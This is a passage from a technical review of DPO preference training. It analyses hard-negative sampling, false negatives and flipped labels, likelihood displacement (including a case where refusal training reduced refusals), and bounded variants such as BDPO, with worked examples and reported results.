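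Adding a constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so HPS avoids the problem that the 95% rule from search training has with reward scores. But doubling every score in the example would raise the closest loser's share at $\gamma = 5$ from 83% to 97%, so a value of $\gamma$ that works with one reward model may be far too strong for another.

The full loss requires running all $n$ responses through the model at every step. To save time, Zou and colleagues draw one rejected response for each prompt, with probability $q_i$, and train on that one. Training took 64.4 hours with this shortcut, compared with 62.8 for ordinary DPO and 168.4 for a method that learns from the full ranking.

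The shortcut also shows how close HPS is to DPO. With one sampled loser $y_l$, the loss above becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_1) - r_\theta(y_l) - \log N\big)$$

This is the DPO loss with $\log N$ subtracted from the margin. With 99 losers, $\log N$ is about 4.6, so the model needs a margin of 4.6 to reach DPO's starting loss. That would favour wide margins whichever loser the method drew. The paper's final formula uses a different scaling that cancels $N$, so this effect may not have been present in the experiments.

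### The closest loser

Zou and colleagues prove a result about what HPS does in the limit. As $\gamma$ grows, all the weight moves to the hardest loser. If the number of losers also grows without limit, the model that minimises the loss is the one that maximises

$$r_\theta(y_1) - \max_{j>1} r_\theta(y_j)$$

The argument for training on the gap between the best response and its closest rival is that the model will distinguish good responses from bad ones more reliably and produce less harmful content.

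In the tablecloth example, maximising this gap would teach the model to prefer one wording of a correct answer to another. The proof also assumes that the loser with the highest estimated reward is the one that the model in training scores highest. The method doesn't ensure this, because the estimates come from a separate reward model.

HPS takes its exponential weights from the contrastive method of Robinson and colleagues, who held that a good negative should belong to a different class from the example it is compared with, and that the model should currently represent the two as similar. HPS keeps the second principle but drops the correction for hidden positives that served the first, so its weights contain no term for the chance that a rejected response is acceptable.

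Such a term would matter a lot in the example. If a developer knew that the answers at 0.95 and 0.6 were acceptable and left them out, the answer at 0.2 would get 97% of the weight at $\gamma = 5$. That answer omits the step that removes the greasy mark, which is the kind of mistake that training on hard negatives is meant to prevent.

### What the HPS experiments measured

For each prompt in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, Zou and colleagues generated 100 responses with a language model and scored them with a reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with several losses. To evaluate it, they mainly measured the implicit margin between preferred and dispreferred responses, scored the model's own answers with a second reward model, and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compare answers from different versions.

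| Measure | HH-RLHF, DPO | HH-RLHF, HPS | PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO | PKU-SafeRLHF, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin | 0.349 | 2.723 | −5.441 | −5.359 |
| Reward of the model's answers | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| Wins in direct comparison | 13.6% | 58.7% | 11.2% | 56.1% |

Ties made up the remaining 27.7% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 32.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF. HPS also beat the model as it was before preference training, by 63.9% to 13.2% on HH-RLHF and 67.1% to 5.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

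The increase in implicit margin on HH-RLHF is the main evidence that HPS teaches a model to reject. It shows that the model learned to separate the two responses, but not that it should have, because learning to avoid an acceptable response also raises the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the probabilities of both responses can fall during DPO training, so the margin can grow even while the chosen response becomes less likely.

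The increase also depends heavily on the settings. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rose from 0.349 to 2.723, but with $\beta = 0.25$ it only rose from −0.206 to −0.146, and with $\beta = 1$ HPS did slightly worse than DPO. Zou and colleagues also added HPS to four other preference losses. On HH-RLHF, it raised the margin each time, by 0.01 to 0.88. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the margin stayed well below zero with or without HPS, which means training had raised the probability of the dispreferred response more than that of the preferred one.

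Raising the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 100 increased the HPS margin on HH-RLHF from 0.600 to 2.723 but left the reward almost unchanged (0.431 to 0.430). In a larger pool, the best rejected response is likely to be closer to the preferred one, so the model was probably learning finer distinctions that did not raise the second reward model's score.

The win rates are harder to dismiss, but they are difficult to reconcile with the almost equal rewards. The two judges may value different things. Zou and colleagues did not adjust the win rates for length, although language-model judges often favour longer answers. They also sampled five answers from each model and reported the highest-scoring one for each metric. This would hide much of the damage that false negatives might do, since the score of a model that had stopped giving many acceptable answers would not fall as long as one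 of its five was good.

A small user study agreed with the win rates. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts from 1 to 5, with one answer from each model. HPS averaged 3.93, DPO 3.82, the full-ranking method 3.69 and the model before preference training 3.63. Using only 30 prompts limits the study's precision. If the difference between HPS and DPO had a standard deviation of half a point across prompts, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.09, so the observed 0.11-point gap could easily be chance.

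### The safety argument for rejecting everything else

Zou and colleagues intend to reject some valid answers to keep out harmful ones, which is reasonable when a harmful answer does much more damage than the loss of an acceptable one. For example, a model asked about poisons can lose several good phrasings of a refusal without much harm.

The weights don't fit this argument well, though. Zou and colleagues scored the responses with a reward model trained to take safety into account. If that model works, harmful responses get low scores, and at $\gamma = 5$ they get almost no weight. HPS trains on them mainly at the start, when $\gamma$ is negative. High values of $\gamma$ would help most with harmful responses that the reward model had overrated. Zou and colleagues argue that a model that learns to reject the hardest loser will reject the easier ones too, but they did not compare fixed values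 of $\gamma$, which would have tested this.

Their version for prompts with more than one valid answer adds a second loss. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both good, the total becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the HPS loss with $y_1$ as the winner, $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the same loss with $y_2$ as the winner and only lower-ranked responses as losers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They report no experiments with it.

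As written, the extension only partly solves the problem, because $y_2$ is still one of the losers in $\mathcal{L}_1$. In the tablecloth example at $\gamma = 5$, $\mathcal{L}_1$ would put 83% of its weight on pushing down the answer at 0.95, which $\mathcal{L}_2$ is supposed to raise. $\mathcal{L}_2$ would put 88% of its weight on pushing down the answer at 0.6, which is also acceptable. Excluding every valid response from the losers in both terms would fix this.

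### Comparing 21 ways to pair responses

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the choice of rejected response more directly. They took four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores, then picked seven responses: the lowest scorer, the highest scorer, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven responses can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets, one for each pairing, and used DPO to train each model on every dataset.

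They evaluated the 84 resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The main measure was the length-corrected win rate. The best results came from choosing a response at $\mu+2\sigma$ or the maximum and rejecting one at $\mu-2\sigma$.

They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table shows the length-controlled win rates with two choices of winner:

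| Rejected response | Chosen: highest scorer | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorer | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

The model scored 23.75% before this training, so even near misses improved it, though by the smallest amount. With the highest scorer as the chosen response, rejected responses scoring anywhere from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$ worked about equally well.

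Pairing the best response with the worst did badly when there were many samples. The win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, because these pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best models. They support this with a calculation in which the DPO loss flattens out as the gap between the best and worst scores grows. But the DPO loss depends on the model's implicit reward margin, not the score gap, so the calculation applies only if pairs with a wide score gap are also easier for the model to separate. The training losses suggest that they are. Another possible reason for the poor results is that the worst of 400 responses is often something odd, such as broken text, that the model would rarely produce anyway.

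The training loss hardly fell when the highest-scoring response was paired with a rejected response at $\mu+2\sigma$. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model could not tell the two responses apart. Noisy labels would have the same effect, since a model can learn little from a nearly random ranking.

The size of the gap may not fully explain these results. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of 400 would lie about three standard deviations above the mean. The gap would then be about $\sigma$ both when the highest scorer was preferred to $\mu+2\sigma$ and when $\mu+2\sigma$ was preferred to $\mu+\sigma$. But the first pair, which had the better responses, gave a win rate of 28.4%, compared with 35.2% for the second. That would make sense if rejecting good responses were itself harmful. However, real reward scores are often skewed, and the highest scorer may have been closer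 to $\mu+2\sigma$ than this calculation assumes.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the rejected response as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, although the worst of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean. The difference probably matters little because the sweet spot is broad. With this rule, win rates generally rose as the number of samples increased from 5 to 200, but the gain over pairing the best and worst of five samples is modest. The best 400-sample DPO result that Xiao and colleagues highlight is 49.1%, compared with 45.2% for their own five-sample baseline and the 48.2% that the baseline's original developers reported.

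A response at $\mu-2\sigma$ is poor only relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt. If a model gets a simple sum right 200 times out of 200, the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ is also right, and rejecting it creates a false negative. Choosing rejected responses at $\mu-2\sigma$ reduces flipped labels and ties, but a rejected response can still be acceptable even if it is worse than the chosen one.

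### Do the two results conflict?

HPS seems to recommend near misses, while Xiao and colleagues found that they gave the weakest results. The two methods overlap more than this suggests. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, weighting them by $e^{\gamma r}$ produces another normal distribution with the same spread, centred on

$$\mu + \gamma\sigma^2$$

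With $\sigma = 0.4$, for example, HPS would start at $\mu-2\sigma$ when $\gamma = -5$, reach the mean halfway through training, and finish at $\mu+2\sigma$. It would spend roughly the first half of training in the range that Xiao and colleagues found best. Some of HPS's improvement could come from that half, but the experiments can't show how much.

The studies also had different aims. Zou and colleagues wanted a model that firmly rejects everything but the best response, and measured this mainly by the implicit margin. Xiao and colleagues wanted better answers to general questions and measured win rates. Training against a near miss could widen the margin without teaching the model anything useful, so both sets of results could be correct. The results do conflict on the closest thing to a shared measure, because HPS also won most of its direct comparisons with DPO. But only Xiao and colleagues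 corrected for length, and they used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for most of their models, compared with 0.1 for HPS.

A third study helps explain when the rejected response matters. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also derived the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

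$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Swapping one kind of bad response for another mostly changes $\pi_l$ where $\pi_w$ is tiny, so the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for good responses stays about the same. Near misses resemble the chosen responses, so they raise $\pi_l$ where $\pi_w$ is high, and the model gains less from the good answers. This fits the results from Xiao and colleagues, which were nearly flat between $\mu-2\sigma$ and $\mu$ but fell steeply above $\mu$.

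For general helpfulness, the evidence favours training against a response that is clearly below average rather than a near miss. Xiao and colleagues varied the rejected response while holding the rest of the set-up fixed, which Zou and colleagues did not do. The case for HPS is strongest in safety, where the runner-up might be harmful, but testing it would require checking whether the responses HPS taught the model to avoid were actually harmful. Running HPS with $\gamma$ fixed at several values, on the same samples and with a length-controlled judge, would answer most of the remaining questions.

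### Hard negatives with a definite flaw

A developer can still use hard negatives if there is separate evidence that they are worse than the chosen responses. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) uses a statistical test for this. The task is to choose a combination of edits that makes a document more prominent in AI-generated search answers. Each combination has several measured results. The chosen combination must do significantly better than making no edits, and the rejected one must do significantly worse than the chosen one. If several combinations qualify as the rejected one, the method picks the one that differs from the chosen combination in the fewest edits.

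The rejected option is therefore close to the chosen one in content but clearly lower in score, whereas HPS measures closeness by score alone. A developer could apply the same rule to the tablecloth answers with several independent ratings of each. It would probably exclude the near-duplicate at 0.95, because the ratings would overlap too much. But with enough ratings, the long-winded answer at 0.6 would count as significantly worse even though it is acceptable.

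*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) handles that case by checking each response against a list of criteria. The chosen response must get full marks on the essential criteria, with at most one partial mark. The rejected one must fail at least one essential criterion or get partial marks on at least two. The long-winded answer would meet every essential criterion, so it could not be the rejected response, but the answer that leaves out a step could. If all responses to a prompt are good, this rule produces no pair, whereas best-against-worst pairing would still reject one of them.

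## How training pushes down an acceptable response

When a rejected response is acceptable, the harm depends on how strongly training lowers its probability, how long it keeps doing so, and which responses gain the lost probability. In DPO, the gradient of the loss determines the strength and duration.

### The gradient and its weight

Let $m = \beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]$ be the implicit margin of one pair. The loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model never changes, so it drops out of the gradient of $m$. The chain rule then gives

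$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training steps against this gradient. The bracket sets the direction, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair more heavily when the model has moved against the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

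Every implicit margin starts at 0, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whatever its score margin. Later in training, a pair whose implicit margin has reached 3 has a weight of 0.05, while one stuck at −1 has a weight of 0.73, about 15 times as much. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are flipped and, after some training, the clean pairs are at 3 and the flipped pairs at −1. The flipped pairs are 10% of the data but carry 63% of the total weight.

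Only false negatives that contradict the rest of the data behave this way. When the two responses are equally good, the other pairs don't push the model toward either one, so the pair's weight stays near 0.5 until the model memorises the label. When the rejected response is acceptable but worse, the label is correct and the model can fit it as easily as any other. The pair's weight soon falls, but by then training has already made an acceptable response less likely.

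### What weight do wrong labels get in practice?

*ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-resistant loss, warns that DPO's weighting may amplify the effect of wrong labels. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that pairs with nearly identical wording may also get strong updates.

The gap in real training is probably smaller than fifteenfold. *ROPO* also reports that noisy pairs are hard to tell from clean ones by their DPO loss. A pair's weight equals $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$, so if the losses overlap, the weights do too.

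*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) trained models on HH-RLHF and checked which response in each pair they gave the higher probability. DPO rarely changed the order. Implicit margins rose steadily, except on pairs where the model started with the labelled order and later reversed it, so few pairs seem to stay at a negative margin for long. This is only partly reassuring, because a pair with a flipped label loses weight only when the model learns the wrong label.

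The most direct measurements of flipped pairs come from a different method, GAPO, which Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) introduced in *Learning Where It Matters*. GAPO tests how fragile each pair's margin is. For each batch, it finds the small change to the model that would most reduce the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop furthest under that change.

Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random and tracked 2,000 pairs during the first epoch (one pass through the data). By the end, the mean weight of flipped pairs was 16.9% lower than that of clean pairs. In the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% of labels were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest fifth. A low weight was therefore a weak sign of a flipped label, since about 70% of the pairs in the lowest fifth had correct labels and about 70% of the flipped pairs were outside it.

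These are GAPO's weights, so they don't show how DPO would weight the same pairs, but they do suggest a second way for wrong labels to gain influence. In a separate check, ranking pairs by a first-order estimate of fragility gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the size of their margin's gradient (correlation 0.91). If flipped pairs have larger gradients, DPO would take larger steps on them even at equal weights.

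Cho and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with different shares of flipped labels. The table shows how often each trained model's implicit margin favoured the preferred response on test pairs.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
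| 20% | 62.9% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's score by one point, while flipping 10% by a rule that favoured shorter responses lowered it by almost twelve. Random errors largely cancel out across pairs, but a consistent bias is a pattern the model can learn. DPO did slightly better with 20% of labels flipped by length than with 10%, so the individual figures are noisy. Still, the comparison suggests that a bias shared by annotators does more harm than the same number of random mistakes.

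### One label has no finite target

Suppose a share $p$ of raters would prefer the chosen response. Averaged over many labels, the loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, or $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table gives this ideal margin, and the factor by which the model must shift the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to reach it when $\beta = 0.1$.

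| Raters who prefer the chosen response | Ideal implicit margin | Shift in the probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 7 times |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 times |
| 75% | 1.10 | 59,000 times |
| 95% | 2.94 | 6 trillion times |

The factors are large because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or word pieces a model writes one at a time. If the probability of each token in a 200-token response shifts by about 1% in the same direction, the probability of the whole response shifts sevenfold.

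A single label has no finite ideal margin. For a pair with a true preference of 55%, the margin should stop growing at 0.2, but the pair's weight there is still 0.45, so training continues almost as strongly as at the start. By a margin of 3, the model's predicted preference is 95%, although the true split is nearly even.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved that the ideal margin is infinite for any positive $\beta$ if no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response separately. A larger $\beta$ can slow the drift toward that margin, but the ideal margin stays infinite. They argue that real training comes close to these conditions because each pair has only one or a few labels and the model has billions of parameters.

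In practice, developers stop training long before the limit, and a model that has seen many similar pairs with conflicting labels will partly average the labels. The problem therefore grows with repeated passes over the same data. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the squared loss of an alternative, IPO, discourages this drift.

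### How the chosen response can become less likely too

The implicit margin can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 40. The implicit margin is then $0.1 \times (-10 + 40) = 3$, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. But the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response than it was before training.

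In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, even though the loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Displacement happens because both responses depend on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Apart from a shared positive factor, a small DPO step changes them by

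$$\Delta \log\pi_\theta(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log\pi_\theta(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. If $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, a small training step changes the chosen log-probability by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of the step size. Both responses become less likely, but the margin between them grows by 3. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement and derives similar conditions for a range of losses.

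The chosen response's probability falls only if the overlap exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. However similar the two responses are, this can happen only when the rejected response has the larger gradient, for example because it is longer or the model assigns its words lower probability.

Pairs that differ in only a few tokens can meet both conditions. For example, two maths solutions might be identical except for one number. The push up and the push down cancel exactly on everything before that number. After it, the words are the same but their contexts differ slightly. If the next word has a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.7 after the wrong one, the push up on its score is proportional to 0.1 and the push down to 0.3. Because the contexts are so similar, much of the push down carries over to the correct solution.

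Pal and colleagues, who introduced the DPO variant DPOP with their Smaug models in 2024, proposed that a small edit distance can cause displacement. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. According to *MaPPO* (2025), they showed mathematically and experimentally that the expected DPO gradient often lowers the chosen response's probability.

### Where the probability goes

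The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down one response concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already improbable, so it intensifies as DPO continues to make that response less likely.

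Razin and colleagues showed that training can make the opposite of the chosen response more likely. They trained models to say whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt and one-token answers. When the chosen answer was "No" and the rejected answer was "Never", "Yes" often became much more likely.

Language models represent each token as a list of numbers. In a simplified example, each list has only two numbers, one for agreement and one for plainness, and training changes only the internal state from which the model predicts the answer. Training the model to prefer "No" at $(-1, 1)$ to "Never" at $(-1.5, 0)$ moves that state in the direction $(0.5, 1)$, toward agreement and plainness. This raises the score of "Yes", at $(1, 1)$, more than it raises the score of "No".

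| Token | Initial probability | Push on its score | Initial change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | +0.5 | −0.175 |
| Never | 10% | −0.75 | −1.425 |
| Yes | 30% | +1.5 | +0.825 |

The last column shows each push minus the average push, 0.675, because probabilities depend only on relative scores. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but both become less likely relative to "Yes".

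Real models behaved similarly. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" and a variant of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
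| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe" and variants of "Sure" |

The chosen token's probability fell sharply whether or not the two answers were similar in meaning. When the answers were opposites, that probability moved to other spellings of the chosen word. When they were near-synonyms, it often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

### Measuring which pairs cause displacement

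For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). A hidden embedding is the internal state from which the model predicts the next token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these states over the chosen and rejected responses,

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This is the overlap condition from the gradient calculation, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

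To test it, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs at each of five points from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model on each group with DPO. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance did not predict displacement. But UltraFeedback's responses come from different models, so even its closest pairs may differ by many words. The test therefore provides little evidence about pairs of maths solutions that differ in a single number.

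CHES also reflects length. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response, because its extra tokens add to the overlap without adding to $\|H_w\|^2$. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version when they filtered data.

A high CHES score is different from a small score margin. Two good answers that use different methods can tie for quality while the model represents them very differently, and two solutions that differ by one digit can have nearly identical internal representations even though only one is right. The near-duplicate tablecloth answer is probably close in both quality and representation. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a third measure, calling a pair noisy when the model gives its two responses similar likelihoods. The paper argues that such pairs still contain useful information. Its method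 tries small random changes to the model and learns from whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models solely to make them refuse unsafe requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, they sampled two responses from the model. They preferred refusals to answers that complied, and used a reward model to break ties.

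The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on requests held out of training.

Most of the rejected refusals were false negatives, since the developers wanted the model to refuse. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so which refusal was preferred made little difference. Labels on a pair of refusals also don't favor complying, since they only raise the probability of one refusal and lower that of the other. Displacement explains the drop in refusals better than the labels do, because probability moved from both refusals to answers that complied.

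When Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusals fell again. Adding supervised training on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, so the filter probably kept mostly pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. Selecting those pairs directly might have worked as well.

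Razin and colleagues note that direct preference training has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

### Limiting the push on the rejected response

*Rethinking DPO* proposes bounded DPO (BDPO), which limits how much the model can reduce its loss by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the current and reference probabilities:

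$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The implicit margin then becomes

$$m_{\text{BDPO}} = \beta\Big[h_\theta(y_w) - \log\big(\lambda e^{h_\theta(y_l)} + 1 - \lambda\big)\Big]$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds only $0.1 \times \log 2$, or 0.07, to the margin. Any further increase has to come from the chosen response.

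In DPO, the push down on the rejected response's log-probability always equals the push up on the chosen response's. In BDPO with $\lambda = 0.5$, the push down is half as strong as the push up at the start of training, 9% as strong once the rejected response is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and 1% as strong once it is a hundredth as likely.

The method also limits displacement. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, or half when $\lambda = 0.5$. The proof covers only a dataset with one pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises.

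*Rethinking DPO* compares BDPO with two other remedies. DPOP subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$m_{\text{DPOP}} = m - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\beta h_\theta(y_w)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. DPO+NLL adds the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response. In a small training run, DPO made both responses less likely, while all three alternatives made the chosen response more likely. The supervised loss moved the model furthest from its reference.

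| Test | DPO | DPOP | DPO+NLL | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 25.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| Instruction-following, 7-billion-parameter model | 72.7 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| School mathematics, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 27.5 | 29.0 | 26.9 | 30.0 |

BDPO scored highest each time, but its leads are small given that each method was run only once. The instruction-following test has only 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of up to about two points.

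*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty that keeps the model near its reference. This change also reduced displacement, mainly in tests on one model and dataset.

None of these methods corrects a wrong label, and some could make its effect worse. On a flipped pair, BDPO still raises the worse response and must get most of its margin by doing so. DPO+NLL is riskier because its supervised term does not weaken as the model fits the pair. At the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a supervised weight of 1, that term pushes the chosen response up 20 times as hard as the DPO term does. BDPO should help with ties and acceptable losers because it pushes the rejected response down less, but *Rethinking DPO* did not test pairs of known types.

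### Telling the two harms apart during training

Displacement and false negatives can occur separately. If the rejected tablecloth answer is the one that would ruin the cloth, the label is right, but training can still make the chosen answer less likely. If the rejected answer is the long-winded correct one, training may make the chosen answer more likely, as the developer intended, but also teach the model to avoid a good response.

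| | Chosen response becomes more likely | Chosen response becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected response is bad | Intended result | Displacement |
| Rejected response is better, equal or acceptable | Harm from a false negative | Both harms |

The implicit margin can rise in all four cases, so developers should log $h_\theta(y_w)$ and $h_\theta(y_l)$ separately. *ACPO* (2026) logs both, each multiplied by $\beta$, for models that process images and text. Under DPO, the chosen value rose at first and then fell to about +2, while the rejected value fell to −25. The paper calls this displacement, but the chosen value was still positive, meaning the chosen responses were more likely than under the reference model, so displacement had not yet occurred by Razin and colleagues' definition. Developers should therefore record the starting value and the peak.

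*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a significant part of displacement came from a few outlier tokens whose probability dropped sharply. Averaging over the whole response can hide these drops, but logging the largest single-token drop in each response would reveal them.

These numbers don't measure whether a rejected response was acceptable, so the developer needs pairs that people have checked, such as the 1,000 from the audit described earlier. The developer should average the logged values separately for each audit finding. If the chosen response becomes less likely on true negatives, displacement is occurring despite correct labels. If $h_\theta(y_l)$ falls as far on acceptable rejected responses as on bad ones, the model is learning to avoid both equally. On flipped pairs, a rising margin means the model is learning to rank the worse response higher.

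The developer should also log the weight $\sigma(-m)$ for each group. If flipped labels make up 10% of the audited pairs but 30% of their total weight, they have a disproportionate influence on training. A high weight on an unaudited pair is only a reason to check its label, because a difficult pair with a correct label can have the same weight.

The last thing to log is the quality of new answers, because the values for existing pairs don't show where the lost probability went. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that the DPO loss can improve without improving a model's win rate, and recommends using win rates to choose which saved version of a model to keep. For the two models trained to refuse, that would mean measuring refusals throughout training, since their DPO loss kept falling as they complied with more unsafe requests.

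## Testing whether close pairs help or harm a model

The gradient shows how DPO can make an acceptable response less likely, but not how much worse the finished model becomes. To measure this, researchers train copies of one model on close pairs and on wide-margin pairs and compare their answers. Ideally the two sets would differ only in their margins, but none of the studies below quite achieves this, and their conclusions differ about what makes close pairs harmful.

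### Three subsets sorted by margin

The most direct test comes from Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They used UltraFeedback and took each pair's score margin from the dataset's own ratings. Close pairs are common in the dataset, though the paper's figures are inconsistent. They describe about half of the 61,000 pairs as less than one point apart, but their counts by cut-off put 31% below one point and 50% below 1.5.

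Pang and colleagues split the dataset into three bands by margin, drew 5,000 pairs at random from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. GPT-4.1 then compared the models' AlpacaEval 2 answers with those from GPT-4-Turbo. Training on the pairs with the widest margins gave the highest win rate, and the rate fell as the margins narrowed, with or without a correction for length. On the closest pairs, the training loss also fell more slowly and the implicit margin stayed smaller. This could mean the distinctions were subtle or the labels were close to random.

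The three bands also contained different prompts and chosen responses. On a ten-point scale, the chosen response in a pair five points apart must score at least 6, while in a pair half a point apart the chosen response could score 3 and the rejected one 2.5. The wide band therefore probably had better chosen responses, which could explain some of its advantage.

In a smaller experiment, Pang and colleagues used DPO to train on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high score and, separately, on 2,000 pairs in which both had the same low score. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

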